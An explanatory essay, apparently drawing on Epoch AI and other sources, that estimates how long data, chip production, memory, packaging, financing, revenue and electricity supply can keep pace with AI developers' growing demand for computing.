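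largest run = 6 × T × T/20 = 0.3 × T²

Ten trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as much text is enough for a run four times as large, because the model grows along with the dataset. So if training compute grows 4x a year, this rule requires only twice as much text each year. Datasets have grown faster than that, at 2.7x a year.

T here is the effective number of tokens, which can differ from the raw count. In one high-end example, Epoch AI supposes that developers discard 80% of the available data as too low in quality and train on the rest ten times, which makes the effective stock twice the raw one. Coal can't be reused this way because burning it uses it up.

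The report's fourth limit is the minimum time that data takes to pass through a large model. Epoch AI gives a range for each of the four limits. It assigns each input a low, middle and high value, draws thousands of random combinations, and reports the range that contains 80% of the results. Some inputs are correlated in these draws. For example, if investors pay for many more chips, they will probably pay for more power too, and if chips improve slowly, developers will probably train for longer.

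Estimating the largest training run possible by a fixed date avoids the instability of estimating when demand will overtake supply. If supply grows 3.3x a year instead of 3x, the largest run possible after six years is 1.8 times as large. In the tenfold case, the same change moves the crossing from 8 years to 12. The fixed-date method's weakness is that it relies on supply forecasts. Epoch AI deliberately assumed that data centres would get no more power than utilities and analysts were predicting in 2024, even though it thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more. The method also estimates only what is feasible, and a feasible run isn't likely to happen until someone decides to pay for it.

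The two methods can be combined. Epoch AI extends the trend in training compute to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Dividing the largest run that a limit allows that year by this figure gives the headroom left. If the limit is ten times the trend in 2030 and rises 2.5x a year while training compute grows 4x a year, developers reach it about five years later. These growth rates are in FLOP, so the 2.5x must already include gains in efficiency. Subtracting those gains from demand as well would count them twice.

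## How long can chip production keep up with AI developers' demand for computing?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip production is also growing fast, but more slowly than this spending. The leading developers have outpaced it by taking a larger share of the world's chips each year, and that share can't exceed 100%. At the growth rates of the past two years, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need all the AI computing in the world between 2029 and 2031. Shortages of memory, packaging or money could end this growth sooner.

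### How fast demand is growing

Training compute has the longest record of any measure of demand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that it has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5x for leading language models. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models since early 2025 because their developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. At the end of that year, xAI had about a third as much computing as OpenAI, so larger runs have probably taken place without outsiders knowing their size.

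Outsiders can at least check whether the trend was feasible. If the largest training run grew 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 40% of their peak speed. OpenAI could therefore have stayed on the trend by using half of those chips for one three-month run.

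Developers' total computing is better documented than their training runs. OpenAI has disclosed data-centre capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing on those dates was equivalent to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100s. Power roughly tripled each year while computing roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The estimates assume that OpenAI counted only the power for servers and other computing equipment. If it also counted power for cooling and the rest of the building, the true H100 equivalents are up to 30% lower.

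The estimates for the other leading developers are less certain because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of their business, such as advertising and cloud rentals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
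| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were running if chips take three months to install.

Anthropic's quarterly computing bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion at the start of 2026 to $6 billion in the spring and nearly $10 billion in the summer. It more than tripled in six months, growing much faster than its longer trend of 4x a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

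Money is an imperfect measure of computing. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the companies renting them out pass on the saving, four times the money buys 5.2 times the computing. If rents rise by 30%, it buys 3.1 times as much. Growth over a few months is an even worse guide to future demand. Epoch AI found in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month, which would multiply it by 4,096 in a year if it continued. The finding shows how badly the researchers want computing, but it is not a sound basis for a forecast.

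### When two developers run out of headroom

The illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing and grow 4x a year, against 3x for the total, comes from Josh You of Epoch AI, who published it in May 2026. Their share rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

A share that starts at 20% and grows by a third each year reaches 40% after ln 2 / ln (4/3), or 2.4 years, and 80% after 4.8 years. 20% is a fair starting point because, on the September estimates, the two companies had 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which is 18% of the computing in operation if installation takes three months and 24% if it takes six.

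The growth of the world total is less certain, and the result depends heavily on it. The table holds the two developers' growth at 4x a year.

| Growth in world computing per year | Years to a 40% share | Years to an 80% share | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 5.2 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| 3x | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 2.5x | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

If the developers slowed to 3x a year while the world grew 2.5x, they would take 8.8 years to reach 100%.

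It is tempting to read the 2.5x row as the current forecast, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024. But the developers' share is a share of the installed total, which is still growing faster than the yearly additions to it. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were new that year. If additions then grow 2.5x a year, the total follows this path:

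| End of year | Added during the year | Total sold | Growth in the total | Share of two developers growing 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 3.0x | 20% |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.7x | 30% |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6x | 47% |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 2.5x | 74% |
| 2029 | 521 million | 866 million | 2.5x | 118% |

The total grows faster than 2.5x a year at first because additions in 2025 were large compared with everything sold before. The two developers would need all the world's chips after about 3.6 years, in the second half of 2029, two or three months later than if the total grew at a constant 2.5x a year.

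The difference matters much more if production stops growing. If manufacturers keep adding 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the total still grows by two-thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027, so a planner who saw only the total might think production was still growing. If the two developers' computing grows 4x a year, it would exceed the total in about 20 months.

Less than 80% of the world's computing is available for expansion. About 10% of AI computing since 2022 has gone to China, according to Epoch AI, and American developers can't easily use it. Google, Meta and xAI also want to expand. If all five developers in the earlier table grew 4x a year from their 38% share while supply grew 3x a year, they would need the whole world total after 3.3 years. Much of the remaining computing is already committed under long contracts.

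Developers can sometimes get around this by renting existing chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal moved chips from one leading developer to another, so it increased Anthropic's computing but not the world's supply or the five developers' combined share.

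### Can the world generate enough tokens?

Developers also need chips for inference, which means running their models. OpenAI used about half its computing for this in 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's newest chips could generate and compares this with what users might want.

The estimate is for a scenario in which every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's computing power, and they work in racks of 72. A rack's speed is limited by the slower of two tasks, doing arithmetic and moving data out of its memory.

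To write each new token, the rack reads the model's parameters from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, so writing 1,000-token answers takes 0.87 seconds of this reading, however many users share it. Each user adds about half a millisecond per answer for reading the memory of their own conversation. The arithmetic can't be shared and takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user for a request of 8,000 tokens. With few users, the processors have to wait for memory. At about 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the rack writes about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding more users doesn't raise that rate.

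Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. At those speeds, and with a common technique that drafts several tokens ahead, one GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second.

All the chips together could generate 20 billion tokens a second if requests were 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million if they were 128,000 tokens long. Coding agents send the longer kind, because they work through long tasks and keep rereading what they have done.

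Demand is harder to estimate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi. About 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If all these daily users matched the Meta or Apple figures, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. This is potential demand, since most engineers don't have an Apple engineer's budget.

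Epoch AI puts the growth of supply at 3.4x a year. For demand it uses the number of tokens that Google processes and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View, both of which have been growing about 10x a year. Demand would then gain on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year, and the crossing formula gives these times:

| Length of request (tokens) | Supply (output tokens per second) | Crossing time with low demand | Crossing time with high demand |
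|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already passed |

Adding older chips and other makers' chips would extend each time by ten months at most. The estimates are consistent with either a shortage today or one that begins in 2030.

The 10x growth rate is the weakest number in the calculation because it is based on a count that treats tokens from small and large models alike, and it comes from a period when prices fell steeply. GPT-4o, for example, cost four to six times less than GPT-4 when it came out. Some of the growth therefore came from people using more tokens because they were cheaper, so demand at a fixed price must have grown more slowly. If that demand grew 5x a year, the 3.2 years in the middle row would become 8.8.

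Supply has also grown faster than the May estimate. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference, the kind that coding agents need, had grown 4.6x in a year, although the chips' 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6x. The 4.6x figure comes from a new index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which operations per second don't measure. With demand growing 10x a year, supply growth of 4.6x a year would extend the 3.2 years to 4.4.

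There is direct evidence that computing is already scarce. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. The 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 is further evidence, since improving chips would ordinarily have pushed rents down. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies was heading for nearly $700 billion in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this was not buying enough computing to meet demand, partly because some of the money goes on leases and power contracts for later years. This evidence doesn't show how large the shortage is, since a 30% rise in price may have been enough to persuade many buyers to wait.

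### Wafers, packaging and memory

Making an AI chip requires logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one limits how many chips manufacturers can finish. Logic dies do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them by etching circuits onto silicon wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Stacks of HBM, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, hold the model's parameters close to the logic dies. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory in an advanced packaging process called CoWoS.

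Epoch AI calculated the share of world component production that the four largest chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used in 2025. It multiplied the number of chips sold by what each chip contains, then compared that with world production. The four companies used more than 90% of the packaging capacity and more than 90% of the memory by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks.

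A 90% share doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because packaging and memory of this kind exist largely to serve AI chips, and AI chip designers would take most of the output even in a glut. Better evidence comes from the sellers. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant he had seen in 25 years in the industry, and the rush for AI memory raised prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit at that time.

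TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. The midpoints of these ranges imply that capacity grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. Because the performance of each chip improves about 1.6x a year, manufacturers need only 1.6x as many chips to sell 2.5x as much computing power as the year before, and 2.5x as many to sell 4x as much. If the number of chips per wafer stayed the same, packaging grew fast enough in 2025 for a 2.5x increase in computing power but not for a 4x increase.

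It is harder to use less memory, because more powerful chips need more of it. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and has 54% more memory. Demand for memory therefore tends to grow with total computing power, not with the number of chips. According to Micron, the world market for high-bandwidth memory grew 1.9x, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and some of that growth may have come from higher prices. Memory production would have to grow faster than that to support 2.5x growth in computing for long. Companies can also stockpile memory, as Chinese buyers reportedly did in late 2024 before American export controls took effect.

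AI chips could still take a much larger share of the world's logic dies. If they use 12% now, their makers could use about eight times as many before taking the whole supply. If wafer production stayed fixed, that would take about 4.5 years with AI's use growing 1.6x a year, or 2.3 years with it growing 2.5x a year. Phone and laptop makers would have to give up their dies along the way, and they would presumably bid to keep them.

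Manufacturing also takes time. TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If installation takes another three months, a buyer whose demand grows 4x a year will need 2.2 times as much computing when the chip starts running as when its manufacture began. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, so some of this delay is avoidable. New factories take years to build, so memory companies must decide now how much capacity to add for the end of the decade. If they build for 4x annual growth and demand grows more slowly, they will have more factories than they need.

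### The 2024 projection for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report projected that a developer could have between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents for its largest training run in 2030. This range excludes chips that other developers would hold or that would be running existing models. We can compare it with recent sales by applying the report's estimate that about 26% of the world's chips would be available for the largest run.

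| Growth in yearly sales after 2025 | Total sold by the start of 2030 | 26% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 million | 19 million |
| 1.5x | 182 million | 47 million |
| 2x | 420 million | 109 million |
| 2.5x | 866 million | 225 million |

Even if sales had stopped growing in 2025, the result would almost reach the bottom of the range, and so far they have kept growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, about half of what all manufacturers together had sold a year earlier. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July.

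The 26% may now be too high. OpenAI, which probably had more computing than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, had about 11% of the computing in operation. If the largest developer kept that share and used 80% of it for one training run, the run would have 76 million H100-equivalents by 2030 if chip sales grew 2.5x a year. If sales grew 1.5x a year, it would have 16 million, which is below the range.

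The memory shortage makes the 2.5x row doubtful. If memory supply keeps growing 1.9x a year and computing power can grow no faster, the result will be slightly below the 2x row. That is still well within the range, so a shortage severe enough to hold back developers in 2026 is compatible with a projection that seemed enormous when it was made two years earlier.

### Paying for the chips

World capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output and 3% of American output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If world spending grew at that rate, it would reach 10% of today's world output in just over four years.

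Cloud companies paid for most of the expansion out of their profits, but they are nearing the limit of what those profits can cover. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep increasing their spending.

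The bill grows much faster if the leading developers use up their headroom and still want 4x growth, because world production would then have to grow 4x a year as well. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective annually, spending would have to roughly triple each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is more than a quarter of the world's current annual output. You concludes that this could happen only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth.

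Money looks like less of an obstacle for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, could plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. Another $15.2 billion went to five data centre projects totalling 1.43 GW.

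Most of the lenders were protected against losses. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google gave similar support to the data centres. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion of chip debt, who don't have Broadcom's support and are repaid last, asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

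These deals show that investors will fund a young company on the strength of its expected revenue, at least when an established company shares the risk. It is unclear how much they will fund this way. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as large a guarantee as in the first deal, the guarantees would total about $580 billion, although Broadcom's exposure would fall as the developers paid off their leases. If one developer failed to pay, lenders could become more cautious towards all of them.

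Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower investment. Investors probably won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They are more likely to fund an expansion of about tenfold, see whether it earns a return, and then decide on the next. If each tenfold step takes one year, computing can grow 10x a year, but if planning and construction stretch each step to two years, growth falls to 3.2x a year, and at three years it falls to 2.2x. Private lenders can shorten the wait by committing money before they see results, as some of Anthropic's lenders did.

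### Can revenue keep growing fast enough?

The best argument that the growth can continue is that customers are paying for it. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and in 2026 it has been growing at a rate of 7.5x a year, which is faster than the two companies' spending on computing.

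Anthropic no longer depends on investors for most of its computing bill. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, even its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, more than the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. It also has staff and other costs to pay.

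For the industry as a whole, revenue is much further from matching spending. The two companies' $105 billion is about a tenth of the world's yearly capital spending on AI. If capital spending grew 1.7x a year, their revenue would match it after 2.6 years by growing 4x a year, or after 4.0 years by growing 3x. This comparison is harsh because some of the spending is for Google's and Meta's own products and the chips will earn money for several years. But suppliers are building in the expectation that someone's revenue will grow this much.

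Revenue also can't keep growing 4x a year for long. Starting from $105 billion, it would exceed the world's current annual economic output in about five years.

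## How long can electricity supply keep up?

In June 2026 the computers at Colossus 2, xAI's data centre near Memphis, could draw about 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace one site would need 5 GW by mid-2028. The United States can probably generate enough electricity for AI until about 2030. Delivering several gigawatts to one place is harder, because new plants, power lines and transformers take years to build.

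### One site, one region, one country

A single site can use only what a nearby plant or the local lines can deliver. The largest American power station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and companies have already committed much of the output of existing plants under long contracts. In one case described in Epoch AI's 2024 report, Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus. Two utilities tried to limit the company to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let it avoid its share of the grid's costs. The report concluded that a single campus could probably obtain between 1 and 5 GW by 2030.

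A region has more power, but other customers use most of it. Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, with nearly 300 data centres and a peak capacity of 5 GW in 2024. The main local utility, Dominion, expected its data-centre load to quadruple in fifteen years, which is growth of about 10% a year. At that rate the region would reach around 10 GW by 2030, and a 10 GW training run would need every data centre there.

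Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but more than a quarter of Virginia's and more than 20% of Ireland's, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity and produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. A 6 GW training run would use only a little over 1% of that average, but Northern Virginia could barely supply it.

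### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including servers and cooling. For the run 5,000 times larger in Epoch AI's 2024 report, the expected savings from better chips (4x), lower precision (2x) and longer runs (3x) give:

27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,700 MW, or about 6 GW

The power needed depends heavily on how long the training run lasts. Llama's training took 72 days, and tripling that gives 216 days. If developers kept runs at 72 days, the same training would need 17 GW. Either way, it would use about 30 TWh if the cluster ran at full power. That is about 100 times what Grok 4's training used, but less than 1% of the electricity the United States generates in a year.

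A year later Epoch AI repeated the exercise with EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW, compared with 22 MW for GPT-4 in early 2023. It projects 1 to 2 GW by 2028. Epoch AI's summary gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030.

The two forecasts assume similar gains in hardware efficiency. The 2024 report's factors of four and two multiply to an eightfold gain over six years, or 41% a year. EPRI assumes 33% to 52% a year, including gains from lower precision. The forecasts differ more on the length of training runs, which the 2024 report expected to grow 20% a year and EPRI expects to grow 10% to 20%. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and a developer who trains for most of a year risks finishing with an outdated model.

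EPRI's range is wide because the power needed for the largest run could grow 2.2x or 2.9x a year. The rates differ by about a third, which compounds to a fourfold difference over five years. The lower rate extends the recent trend, while the higher one assumes that developers who can't lengthen their runs will build bigger clusters to keep training compute growing 4x to 5x a year. They could instead let training compute grow more slowly, and then power demand would stay nearer the bottom of the range.

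### How fast the largest site is growing

The computing power of the largest site has grown faster than its electrical power. Epoch AI finds that the single-site record for computing has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. Electrical power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, so computing per watt at the record sites has grown about 40% a year.

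That matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of how fast leading chips are improving, but the match is partly luck. The computing trend is based on ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and opening dates within the likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. With power growing 2.3x a year, that range implies an annual gain in computing per watt of anywhere from zero to 120%.

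At ten months per doubling, the power record would reach 5 GW after log₂(5,000/946), or 2.4 doublings, which takes 24 months.

| Size for comparison | Power | Time from June 2026 | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest campus that companies were discussing in 2024 | 5 GW | 2.0 years | Mid-2028 |
| Largest US power station | 6.8 GW | 2.4 years | Late 2028 |
| All Northern Virginia data centres in 2030, as projected in 2024 | 10 GW | 2.8 years | Spring 2029 |
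| Average US generation in 2023 | 477 GW | 7.5 years | End of 2033 |

These figures are for IT power, which excludes cooling. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to get a facility's total, and using the total would make each date three to five months earlier. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates for individual sites to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size moves the dates by five months.

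The 7.5-year figure tests whether the trend can last, as Bartlett's calculation of one person per square metre did for population growth. Nobody expects one campus to use as much electricity as the whole country now generates. The figure shows that growth in the largest site must slow before the end of 2033, but not how much sooner.

Construction data suggest that the slowdown has already begun. By November 2026 the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had taken the record with 1,037 MW. That was 10% above June's record, whereas the trend would have given an increase of about a third. Among the sites Epoch AI can see being built, the last expected to take the record is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. The trend would give about 4,700 MW by then.

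If the record follows these projects, it will grow about 1.6x a year and reach 5 GW in early 2030. Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started, so its list could miss a site that starts later. But Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less, so a site begun in 2027 would have little time to overtake Fairwater by May 2028.

Computing at the largest site could return to its trend even if power doesn't, because newer sites get more computing from each kilowatt. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of IT power. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 2.2 when it reaches 1.7 GW in early 2028. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, it expects Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to bring the record back to trend.

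### How much electricity AI uses now

The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres of all kinds used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Our World in Data gives the IEA's total for 2025 as 485 TWh, so the 2024 total was about 415 TWh. The table shows the IEA's main projection for 2030.

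| Type of data centre | 2025 | 2030 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 TWh | 465 TWh | 25% |
| Other | 330 TWh | 480 TWh | 8% |
| All | 485 TWh | 945 TWh | 14% |

The IEA therefore expects total use to grow more slowly than in 2025, and only a little faster than the 2020 to 2025 average of 12% a year.

The 155 TWh for AI is an average of 18 GW over the year, well below Epoch AI's 30 GW. The figures are compatible because capacity grew rapidly during 2025 and data centres don't always run at their maximum.

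Chip sales suggest much faster growth than the IEA projects. If sales follow their recent trend, manufacturers will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Those chips would need 34 to 40 GW, assuming the efficiency of Colossus 2 and an extra 20% to 40% for cooling. Installing them would take the world's AI capacity past 60 GW. The IEA projects that AI will use 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW, which requires about 65 GW of capacity if data centres draw 80% of their maximum. AI would therefore reach the IEA's 2030 level in 2027.

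Either the IEA's projection is too low or a shortage of power will leave many of those chips unused in warehouses. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA one of the most conservative forecasters of AI's electricity demand. The IEA does expect bottlenecks to limit how fast data centres expand in the near term.

Even present use is uncertain. S&P Global estimates 788 TWh for 2025, about 60% more than the IEA. Its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably used 150 to 200 TWh and so explains up to two-thirds of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from S&P's method, which starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

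Epoch AI was also cautious about growth in its 2024 report. It estimated that American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would grow 15% a year to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The developer with the most power could put 26% of the AI capacity, about 8 GW, into one training run spread across the country. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch put the power available for such a run at 2 to 45 GW.

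The 2024 projection implied that AI capacity would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023. If half of the world's 30 GW was in the United States at the end of 2025, the share Epoch AI assumed in its work with EPRI, American AI capacity had roughly doubled each year and already reached 15 GW. The projection relied on utilities' forecasts, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much power AI companies could find.

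### Waiting for power

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that electricity limits American computing more tightly than chips or data do. It focuses more on delivering electricity than on generating it. Epoch AI's 2024 report gives typical waits for each part of the supply, and the last column below shows how much the single-site record would grow during each wait if it kept doubling every ten months.

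| What the developer waits for | Typical wait | Growth in the record meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new gas or solar plant | Under 2 years | Up to 5x |
| A large transformer | Up to 2 years | Up to 5x |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | 5 years | 64x |
| A long-distance transmission line | 10 years | About 4,100x |

A developer who waits five years for a connection would by then need one 64 times as large as the biggest site's in the year they applied. Developers will look for power elsewhere long before demand grows 4,100-fold, so it won't grow that much while a company builds a power line.

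The waits have several causes. Before connecting a gigawatt of new load, engineers have to study whether the whole system can still balance supply and demand. Transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the data centre, come from a small industry that can't expand quickly. The IEA reports that supplies of both transformers and gas turbines tightened over the past year, and that the number of projects is straining the agencies that approve them.

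Some of these delays come from policy. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, argues that the United States is technically able to produce the gas and build the pipelines and plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Anthropic has proposed a single environmental review covering data centres as a class, and leasing federal land to developers so that they can avoid state and local zoning. Anthropic points out that China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in one year, while the United States added several dozen GW. Faster permitting would shorten the wait for approval but would not increase the supply of turbines.

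### Requests for a terawatt

AI companies have asked American grid operators for connections totalling roughly 1,000 GW, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI Power Crisis* (2026). That is more than twice the combined average output of all the country's power plants.

Most of these requests can't be for data centres that anyone will fill soon. A terawatt would power about 590 million H100s, but by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million worldwide.

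Speculative requests make sense for each company that files them, because a developer that doesn't know which utility will connect it first gains by applying to several and loses little by later dropping the applications it doesn't need. But every extra application lengthens the queue, which gives other developers a reason to apply earlier and more often. SemiAnalysis calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

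Announced projects are also an unreliable measure of demand. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre campuses of over 100 MW that companies have announced since early 2021. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power off the grid. No site exceeds 2.3 GW on Epoch AI's list, which includes only projects under construction with a good chance of completion.

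Overestimating demand can raise prices for other customers. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that some observers blame these increases more on the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts than on real growth in demand.

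Texas also has many new data centres, but its prices depend less on forecasts, and they rose only about as much as the national average. The two markets differ in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Still, a utility that built for every request would risk repeating the mistake of 1999, when forecasters expected computers to use half the grid's electricity.

### Can developers buy their way past the grid?

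Many analysts think getting enough power will add expense and delay for AI companies but won't stop them. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that if a developer had to pay for its own gas plants with carbon capture, this would add about 20% to the cost of its H100 chips. Epoch expected the figure to rise to 40% by 2030, because it assumed that chips would become cheaper faster than they became more energy-efficient.

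More recent rates reverse that conclusion. Chips now become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year. After six years, a dollar spent on chips buys 4.8 times as much computing, but each operation uses 7.5 times less energy, so the chips bought with that dollar draw about a third less electricity. If the price of power equipment stayed the same, the extra cost would fall to about 13%.

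Leaving chips idle costs much more than powering them. The 590,000 H100s that a gigawatt supports cost $17.7 billion at $30,000 each. If they last five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $3.5 billion. The electricity to run them for a year costs about $760 million at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres paid in 2024. A developer would therefore do better to pay double or triple for electricity today than to wait a year for a cheaper supply.

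xAI acted on this reasoning in Memphis. Its first Colossus data centre began operating in 2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*, and about a dozen gas turbines on the site supplied the rest. The company brought 140 MW into operation in 122 days. People nearby bore some of the cost. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in surrounding neighbourhoods.

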